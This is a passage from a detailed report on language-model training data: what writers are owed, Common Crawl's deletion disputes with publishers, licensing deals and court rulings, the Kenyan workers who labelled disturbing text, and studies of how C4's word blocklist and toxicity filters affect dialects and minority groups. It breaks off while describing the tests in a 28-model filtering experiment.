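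Removing a typical blog post from 15 trillion tokens would make no measurable difference to the model, so a developer bargaining over that post alone would offer almost nothing. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a 700-word page would earn its author $1.50. Finding the author could easily cost more, since most web pages don't identify their authors in a form that software can read.

Kandpal and Raffel chose replacement cost because they wanted to know what compensation the writers are owed, and the writers contributed labour. The choice is also practical. Most developers disclose only how much text they used, so outsiders can't price its contents. Strictly measuring what one document contributes would mean training another model without it, and approximations that need less computation are either still too slow for large models or too inaccurate to base payments on.

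The argument that a single document has almost no value is also weaker than it seems. If it applied to every page, the whole corpus would be nearly worthless, yet there would be no model without it. So the $24 billion is a reasonable low estimate of the labour that went into the text, but a poor guide to a negotiated price.

One argument that developers owe the writers nothing is that a model learns from text much as a person does. Kandpal and Raffel describe an engineer who reads a free blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up the company's software and gets a raise. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger money. But a chatbot, unlike one engineer, can answer the blog's readers directly and so compete with the people who wrote its training text.

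Compulsory payment could also concentrate the industry in fewer companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten model developers. The cost exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded total revenue. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, a share of what a model earns, as an alternative to paying up front.

### Common Crawl's users and donors

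Much of the argument about payment has centred on Common Crawl. Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and that over 10,000 research papers cite it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* said the archive made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the predecessor of the first ChatGPT model. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation paper concluded that today's generative AI probably could not have been built without the archive (quoted in Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

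For about fifteen years, nearly all of Common Crawl's money came from a family trust set up by its founder, the technology entrepreneur Gil Elbaz. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each. How much it now depends on such donors is disputed. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that donations from AI companies and other organisations are "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" and give donors no control over the archive. News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) calculates from the tax filing for 2024 that over 60% of donated money came from donors with close ties to leading AI companies or data brokers, and that more than half of that came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, which a former Google chief executive funds. The Alliance lobbies for publishers and defines this category of donors broadly,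 but its figure is hard to reconcile with "a small fraction" unless most of the budget comes from something other than that year's donations.

### The Atlantic's investigation

In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles from paywalled newspapers and magazines. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* explains that many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to check for a subscription and hide the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs the script, so it saves the whole article.

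Skrenta replied the same day that CCBot doesn't go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be true. CCBot takes what the publisher's server sends to anyone who asks, and the publisher sends it expecting a script in the browser to hide it. The disagreement is over whether ignoring that script counts as getting around a paywall.

The charge about deletion is more serious. *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and in November it said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made a similar request in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of the content from the Alliance's members had been removed. Other publishers were told that 50% of their content had been removed, then 70%, then 80%. Reisner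 found large numbers of these articles still in the archive, and the file dates showed no sign that the contents had been edited since 2016.

Common Crawl's public search tool made this hard for publishers to discover. It showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, though most of those crawls contain *Times* articles. Reisner found similar false results for over 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its pages were gone.

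Skrenta denies misleading anyone. He says the archive uses a file format that can't be edited without breaking the files, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public tools. He also says the search tool was never meant to confirm a deletion. The file format plausibly explains why the articles are still there, but not how a lawyer could report half of them removed. Skrenta didn't tell Reisner where the percentages came from.

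### The opt-out register and the publishers' letters

Two months before the article appeared, Common Crawl (2025) had published a register of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of the archive didn't know about the requests. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that another 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the register through the News Media Alliance in April 2026. The Alliance's entry now covers more than 900 news sites.

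The register is only a notice, and nothing in the archive enforces it. A developer can still download a 2016 snapshot that includes a listed newspaper, and FineWeb was built from snapshots going back to 2013. The News Media Alliance therefore wants Common Crawl to delete old pages promptly on request and to change its terms to ban AI use. The current terms require users to indemnify Common Crawl against claims arising from AI training, which the Alliance interprets as encouraging that training.

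In June 2026 Digital Content Next, another trade body for American publishers, went further and sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing protected articles from the group's members and remove those already in the archive. Its lawyers are also examining whether Common Crawl's earlier assurances about deletion amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim could succeed or fail regardless of any ruling on copyright.

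Skrenta declined to comment to Tobitt on the letter. In *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Skrenta says that Common Crawl is refining the register and helping to write a technical standard that would let websites state how others may use their pages. He has rejected an easier step proposed in the Mozilla paper, requiring anyone who uses the archive to credit it. That would have helped publishers trace their articles into training sets. "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves," Skrenta told Reisner, saying that policing users wasn't Common Crawl's job.

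### Permission and the open web

Publishers mainly argue that copyright requires permission before copying, so an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on them. A newspaper has to learn that CCBot exists, block it, and then ask Common Crawl to remove the articles it has already copied. Reporting is expensive, and a chatbot that summarises an article can draw away readers whose subscriptions or page views would have paid for it. A free archive also weakens publishers' bargaining position, since developers have less reason to license articles they can download for free. Critics use the term "data laundering" for companies' commercial use of text that a non-profit collected for research.

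Defenders of the archive reply that nobody could ask permission for billions of pages a month, so requiring it would make the archive impossible. In comments to the British government, Common Crawl argued that "the 'right to read' should encompass the 'right to mine'", meaning that anyone allowed to read a page should also be allowed to analyse it by computer. Linguists, security researchers and historians use the same files as OpenAI. If the archive closed, large companies would still have their own crawlers and the money for licences, while a university department would have neither.

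In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) take this concern further without siding with the AI companies. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for open access to information. They argue that both sides are enclosing the web, AI companies by signing exclusive contracts and ignoring site owners' instructions, and publishers by blocking and suing. They accept that publishers are sometimes right to feel exploited, but they fear a settlement that suits large developers and large publishers and shuts out everyone else.

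Most of the harm publishers describe comes from commercial chatbots, while most of the benefit Common Crawl's defenders describe comes from research. Terms that allowed research but banned commercial training would address much of both arguments, if Common Crawl could enforce them. That would be difficult because anyone can copy its files for free, and a developer that doesn't disclose its training data would be hard to catch.

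### How much text is being withdrawn

Websites use robots.txt, a public file, to list which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary. The file also can't set different rules for different uses of a page, so a newspaper that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to keep its articles out of chatbots also keeps them from linguists who use Common Crawl's data.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains used in three training corpora. They found that in a single year, site owners had used robots.txt to block crawlers from about 5% of all tokens in Google's C4 corpus, and from 28% of the tokens in its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read, restricted 45% of C4.

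PPC Land reports that more than 35% of the thousand most popular websites blocked OpenAI's crawler by August 2024, up from 5% a year earlier, and that Common Crawl's CCBot had overtaken it as the most widely blocked crawler by late 2025. But Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a finding by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, that 30% of scrapes violate explicit instructions in robots.txt.

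Blocking affects only new copies, so text published before 2023 remains in the archive and in every corpus built from it. A law-abiding developer loses recent text, especially from well-maintained sites, which changes the mix of a corpus in the opposite direction from a quality filter. The crawls have also become somewhat smaller. The April 2024 snapshot has 2.7 billion pages, and Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 2.1 billion, of which 479 million are at addresses the crawler had never visited. Blocking may be part of the reason, but Common Crawl also decides how much to fetch each time.

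### What crawlers cost the sites they visit

Websites pay to serve pages to crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that is most expensive to serve.

The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so they are cheap to send. Requests for obscure pages have to go to a central data centre, which costs more. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers go through everything. Going by Wikimedia's two percentages, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. These figures cover search engine crawlers and other bots as well as those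 run by AI developers, and Wikimedia didn't convert them into dollars.

Websites used to get readers in return for being crawled, because search engines send people to the pages they crawl. But the internet company Cloudflare calculated that in July 2025 Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visitor it referred to a website, and OpenAI crawled 1,091. Common Crawl has a good case that its shared archive reduces crawling, because developers who use it don't have to visit each website separately. This only works if they use the archive instead of their own crawlers, and the largest developers use both.

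### Licences and settlements

AI companies pay some owners of text. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) lists dozens of their agreements with publishers, most without a published price. The licence amounts in the table come from press reports.

| Agreement | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offers to news publishers, 2024 | $1 million to $5 million a year each | Training on their articles |
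| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years | Use of its newspapers' content |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Use in Meta's AI products |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | Pirated copies of about 480,000 books |

News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, has the largest reported news deal with OpenAI, worth about 1% of the $24 billion it would cost to write FineWeb. The comparison is loose because many of these deals also pay for showing current articles in a chatbot's answers, and a publisher can withhold those much more easily than articles already in the archive. One industry figure told a Reuters Institute journalist that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The people who wrote forum posts and personal pages, which make up much of the web's text, have nobody to negotiate for them.

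The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement works out at roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees, while Kandpal and Raffel's method prices a novel at $150. The higher figure reflects legal risk more than the value of the text, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per wilfully infringed work. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was lawful, and Anthropic paid because it had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's approval to July 2026 and overstates the sum's significance by calling it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

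### The courts in late 2026

American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for the original. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of November 5, 2026, the courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

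Two rulings in June 2025 favoured developers on narrow grounds. In *Bartz*, the judge treated training on books as fair use but keeping a pirated library as a separate matter. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their sales, and suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings depended on their facts.

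In the first ruling from an appeals court, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit went the other way and upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. Mills reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. If other courts took that view, every deal in the table would help plaintiffs in later lawsuits by providing evidence of such a market.

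The judges were more cautious. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that they stressed this was not a generative AI case. Ross had also built a competitor to the database it copied from, which makes market harm easier to show than for a general chatbot. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit (Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware), and the *Times* is suing OpenAI in New York.

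In a newer case, *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave, a browser and search company, of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI developers as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. This case may matter more for Common Crawl, which also supplies other people's text to developers, though it charges nothing.

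### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer could avoid the dispute by using only text whose authors allow reuse or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues tried this in 2025 with the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus from 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, government documents, computer code and Wikipedia. They had to check sources carefully because people often repost someone else's work under an open licence they have no right to grant.

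The Common Pile team first compared corpora by training small models on each, the same size as FineWeb's ablation models. The Common Pile produced better models than earlier openly licensed collections, but FineWeb produced better ones still. The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Comma was relatively strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday reasoning, probably because few people openly license their personal blogs or pages about their hobbies.

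Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since trained models of this size on many times more text. Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored far higher than either Comma model. The Common Pile is too small to show whether open text could match unlicensed text at that scale, and the longer Comma run already had to repeat some sources many times. So the experiment shows that a useful model doesn't require unlicensed text, but not how much worse a leading model would be without it.

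### The people who label disturbing text

Removing toxic text also takes human labour, because people have to read and label the examples that train a toxicity classifier. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company, beginning in November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled them for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted the labels for a detector that would screen ChatGPT's output and could also remove toxic text from future training data.

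The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Even the highest rate was only about half the wage that Kandpal and Raffel chose as a deliberately low price for writing. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its premises, managers and other costs. Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

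All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of child abuse. They could see counsellors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama disputed this and said therapists were available at any time. The company ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. In 2023, several former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

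Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is among labellers. The closest evidence from a larger group comes from people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. A psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them, in reports prepared for their lawsuit against Meta and Sama. These moderators watched videos as well as reading text, though, and people who join a lawsuit are more likely than their colleagues to have been harmed.

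## C4 and its list of banned words

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an English corpus that Google researchers made in 2019 from one Common Crawl snapshot. They built it to train T5, a family of models that treat translation, summarising and question answering as turning one text into another (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). FineWeb's developers later reused most of C4's filtering rules. The most disputed rule deletes every page that contains any word from a list of obscenities.

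The researchers started from Common Crawl's ready-made text for April 2019 and applied nine rules.

| Rule | What fails it | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Line ending | No full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The line |
| Line length | Fewer than 3 words | The line |
| Browser warnings | The word "Javascript" | The line |
| Page length | Fewer than 5 sentences | The page |
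| Placeholder text | The phrase "lorem ipsum" | The page |
| Code | A curly bracket | The page |
| Language | Less than 0.99 probability of being English | The page |
| Repetition | A three-sentence passage that occurs elsewhere | All copies but one |
| Blocklist | Any listed word | The page |

The result was about 750 GB of text with almost no computer code, which Raffel and colleagues deliberately filtered out. They grouped source code with placeholder text and offensive language as unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind for T5. They justified the blocklist as a way to get more useful text, not as protection for the people who would read a model's output.

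*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed audit of C4. Because running Google's scripts to create the corpus costs thousands of dollars, Dodge and colleagues also published it for download, in three versions that show what the rules removed. In their counts, a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
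| English pages before the other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed fewer than 8% of the pages that had passed every other rule, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages must therefore have been longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with 430 for the pages that stayed. Because a single match is enough to delete a page, long pages are more likely to be deleted, whatever they are about. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words fall at random, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of deletion, a 1,400-word page 13%, and a 10,000-word report 63%.

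### A list made for a search box

The list came from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which published it as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock used it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. To decide on a word, staff asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They called the answers subjective and invited the public to add words. The list has versions in more than two dozen languages.

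The list is sensible for a search box, where a mistake does little harm. If the search box doesn't suggest "sex", someone looking for pictures for a health leaflet can finish typing the word. In C4, the same match removes the whole leaflet from the training data.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary. Google derived the model's tokens from the cleaned corpus, which no longer contained the listed words, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". The model can still write the word, but its training data contained hardly any examples of how people use it.

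### Where C4's text came from

Dodge and colleagues ranked websites by the number of tokens they contributed. The largest source was Google Patents, followed by sites including Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, scientific publishers and a stock advice site. Even in 2019, a "clean" web corpus contained a good deal of text that machines had produced or altered. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so machines had probably translated most of those. Some older patents had also passed through software that reads scanned pages, which introduces spelling mistakes.

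The auditors looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted to see which countries they came from. Just over half were hosted in the United States. For every 100 American pages there were 3.4 from India and 0.03 from Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A writer in Lagos may well use an American server, so hosting is a poor guide to authorship, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

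### What the blocklist removed

The auditors drew 100,000 pages that only the blocklist had excluded and had software sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others were hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and infant care.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "Muslim", "woman" or "gay", and measured how strongly each went with deletion, using pointwise mutual information:

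$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{mention and deletion})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{deletion})}$$

This score is zero if pages with the term are deleted at the average rate, and positive if they are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientations scored highest, well above those for race and ethnicity. When the auditors read a sample of 50 deleted pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about relationships or same-sex marriage. Most of the deleted pages in the sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove. But this is still a high error rate, particularly because a model needs the pages deleted by mistake to learn to write about gay people in ways that are neither offensive nor sexual.

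The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues labelled every page with the dialect that fitted it best, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and American census data.

| Dialect label | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
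| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates are uncertain because the dialect model learned from tweets, which differ a lot from web pages. The model may also have relied partly on slang and swearing to recognise African-American English. If so, some of the 42% results from how the model labels pages. The blocklist made the dialect rarer in C4, but it isn't the main reason for the shortage. Based on the table, about 0.11% of pages would have had this label without the blocklist, compared with 0.07% with it. Most of the shortage arose earlier, from what the crawler collected or from the other rules, whose effect on dialects the audit didn't measure.

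### Use, mention and context

Philosophers distinguish using a word, as when someone shouts a slur, from mentioning it, as when a judge quotes the slur in a ruling. A blocklist can't make this distinction because it only matches characters. It deletes an abusive comment containing the slur, but also the judge's ruling and a linguist's article about the word's history.

A second problem is that many listed words have ordinary uses. "Sex" occurs in pornography, in clinical advice and in laws against discrimination. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs used against them. Dodge and colleagues point out that listeners find one racial slur on the list less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a web page seldom identifies its speaker. The rule therefore removes ordinary conversation among people who have reclaimed a slur, even though it was intended to protect them.

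A lot of hostile text contains no listed word, because threats, innuendo and conspiracy theories can be worded politely. To look for subtler bias, the auditors asked UnifiedQA, a model based on T5, 294,000 questions. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, without giving any evidence, which of them had some good or bad quality. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs with "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". The match between the model's answers and C4 is a correlation, and UnifiedQA had other training too, but it shows that associations of this kind survive a blocklist.

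Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web corpora. Developers kept using them because they are convenient and scale easily to trillions of tokens, as a researcher explains in the blog post *Negative words can be harmful*. The researcher nevertheless calls Shutterstock's list outdated and urges readers to switch to another one.

### Models trained on C4 without its toxic pages

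An alternative to a word list is a classifier that also uses the rest of the sentence. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored every page of C4 with the Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They did this for three thresholds and trained a fourth model on all of C4, using the same architecture and number of training steps for all four. They then ran the RealToxicityPrompts test on the models, in which a model continues each prompt 25 times.

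| Highest score allowed | Pages kept | Chance of a toxic continuation, harmless prompt | Same, toxic prompt | Loss on pages scoring below 0.1 | Loss on pages scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter deleted 15% of the pages. It achieved more than half of the improvement on harmless prompts, and the model hardly got worse at predicting clean text. Tightening the filter from 0.1 to 0.05 deleted another third of the corpus but lowered the rate on harmless prompts by only 0.03. It also raised the loss on clean text by 0.15, which means the model gave each correct token on a typical page about 14% less probability. Overall, the most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered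 one less than a third of its size. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller sets, so the lack of text probably doesn't explain the worse predictions. Raters noticed little difference in grammar or coherence.

Filtering by toxicity score never brought the rate of toxic output close to zero, even for a model trained only on pages scoring 0.05 or lower. The blocklist didn't either. Only 0.6% of C4's pages had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus. But on harmless prompts, the model trained on all of C4 had a rate of 0.44, barely lower than GPT-2's 0.48. Without any prompt, the difference was larger, 0.16 against 0.33. The two models differ in more than their training text, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that toxic output falls in proportion to toxic training text.

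Filtering the output worked better on this test than filtering the corpus. Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopped when a separate classifier found one almost certainly harmless, and otherwise kept the least harmful. On harmless prompts the rate fell to 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the most heavily filtered model, and using both methods brought it to 0.01. However, the model may have to write four times as much text, and anyone with a copy of it can run it without the output filter.

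### Automatic scores and human raters

Welbl and colleagues measured all of these rates with Perspective, which they had also used to choose the training text. As a check, they asked 49 people to judge 300 continuations from each model, with at least three people judging each one. On average, the raters also found the filtered models less toxic.

Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 for toxicity, people found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the filtering got stricter. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective flagged were false alarms. Of the continuations from the model trained with the 0.05 threshold that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

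This is expected of any imperfect classifier once the thing it detects becomes rare. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10 texts in 100 are toxic, it flags 9 of them and about 2 harmless ones, so most flags are correct. If only 1 in 100 is toxic, it flags about 1 toxic text and 2 harmless ones. Once most flags are wrong, a developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score is mostly training the model not to mention gay people.

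### Loss on text about and by minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured the models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in different dialects. Because some text is inherently harder to predict, they compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same text.

The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but more for actresses than for male actors, and more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of all before filtering, and their loss rose the most. So the filter introduced a bias that the unfiltered model didn't have.

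Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, so it typically gave each correct token less than half as much probability in the African-American English tweets. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which tested other ways of making models less toxic, also found that performance worsened more on African-American English.

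The filter did make continuations of tweets in African-American English less toxic. With the strictest filter, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.72 to 0.22 for these tweets and from 0.59 to 0.14 for white-aligned tweets. Perspective rated continuations of the African-American English tweets as more toxic both before and after filtering, but human raters found no clear difference between the dialects in either case. With only 100 samples per combination, they could have missed a modest difference.

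A rise in loss is good evidence of harm to a group, but the absence of one proves little, for a reason that Welbl and colleagues worked out for output filters. Suppose that a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then gives any text at least $\varepsilon$ times its former probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than

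$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If a filter discards 99% of everything the model writes about actresses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.046. Actresses would nearly disappear from the output, while the loss would look almost normal. The formula doesn't apply directly to models trained on filtered text, but the researchers think the same caution applies.

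### Harmful pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Both the blocklist and a single toxicity score treat a suicide-prevention page much like one that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposed a scheme that separates the two. It labels each page for five kinds of harm. For each kind, a page is safe, "topical" if it discusses the harm neutrally, or "toxic" if it promotes the harm or helps to cause it. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it label a million pages from each of three corpora.

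| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm, including extreme diets | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Sexual pages are much rarer in the two filtered corpora than in the raw crawl, but hate and misinformation are, if anything, more common. One reason is that the filters also remove shops, spam and very short pages, so articles and discussions, including harmful ones, make up more of what is left. That also explains the high topical share. FineWeb has almost as large a share of toxic pages as the raw crawl, but the kind of toxic page differs.

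The labels are only moderately accurate. Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o was right about 87% of the pages it labelled toxic, and it found 79% of the pages the experts labelled toxic. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 0.83. Perspective scored 0.63, even after the researchers split each page into short pieces so that it could process text beyond the opening. GPT-4o missed 43% of the toxic pages in the misinformation category and 39% of those in the hate category, where it often confused news reports of hateful remarks with the remarks themselves.

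The hand-labelled set also had a much higher share of harmful pages than the web does. False alarms therefore matter more on ordinary pages, where wrongly flagging 1% of harmless pages would add almost one percentage point to each total in the table. The fall in sexual content is large enough to trust, but the differences in hate are too small.

Labelling a whole corpus with GPT-4o would be far too expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer's F1 score of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not people's, so although it is higher than GPT-4o's score, it doesn't show that HarmFormer is more accurate. On a separate set of short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer scored 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.80.

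### Screens that developers report in 2026

Two corpora described in 2026 were filtered with both the old rules and the new classifiers. Reflection, an American company, pretrained its first open-weight model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed adult content, duplicates and sensitive personal information before training.

Beam's pipeline turns C4's rules into measurements. For each page, the software records the number of blocked words, using a list for the page's language, and the proportion of curly brackets and of "lorem ipsum". It also looks up the site's category in UT1, the list of web addresses from Toulouse that FineWeb uses. Reflection's researchers combined such signals into separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English. A medical page with one listed word therefore need not be removed automatically,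 whereas C4 would have removed it. Code, which C4 largely excluded by removing pages with curly brackets, now makes up 35% of Beam's training text.

The company also tested its quality classifier on pages chosen to be hard to classify, including well-written ones about taboo subjects. The company has no filters yet for particular harms such as self-harm or extremism, but promises them for future models. For now, it relies on post-training to make Beam refuse dangerous requests.

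Meituan's CuraWeb already uses a learned safety score. Li and colleagues first applied a blocklist of spam and adult sites, which removed 5.5% of the pages left after exact deduplication. Later, a 300-million-parameter model trained on half a million pages that GPT-4o had labelled rated each page for safety and for three aspects of its writing. They dropped any page that fell below the threshold on any of the four. They don't report what share of pages failed on safety, and Reflection gives no figures for its adult-content filter. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the newer filters treat dialects and minority groups any better than Shutterstock's list did.

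## A test of quality and toxicity filters on 28 models

Most developers filter their training text for both quality and toxicity. FineWeb's researchers scored their models on exam-style questions but didn't measure abuse, while Welbl and colleagues concentrated on toxic output and loss. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on otherwise identical models. The 2023 experiments remain among the broadest controlled tests of such filters. Quality filtering made the models better at answering questions but, unexpectedly, more likely to write toxic text. Toxicity filtering made them less likely to write toxic text, but worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity.

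### The models and the tests

The researchers pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. One corpus was C4, built without its blocklist and with more duplicates removed, at 226 billion tokens. The other was the Pile, which has 157 billion tokens from 22 sources, including books, scientific papers, court records, computer code and part of Common Crawl. Each version differed from the full corpus in one way, such as a filter or a missing source. Every model trained on about 185 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its corpus.

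To filter for quality, the researchers used the classifier Google had used for GLaM and PaLM, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, and tried four thresholds. To filter for toxicity, they used the Perspective API with five thresholds. They also tried two inverse filters, one removing the 27% of C4 with the best quality scores and the other removing the 8% with the lowest toxicity scores.

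Each model then took three kinds of test:

- **Question answering.** The researchers fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further on examples of the task, and tested it on 27 sets of questions.
- **Recognising toxicity.** They fine-tuned each model on text that carried labels for offensiveness or hate, then tested it on new examples. The score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.
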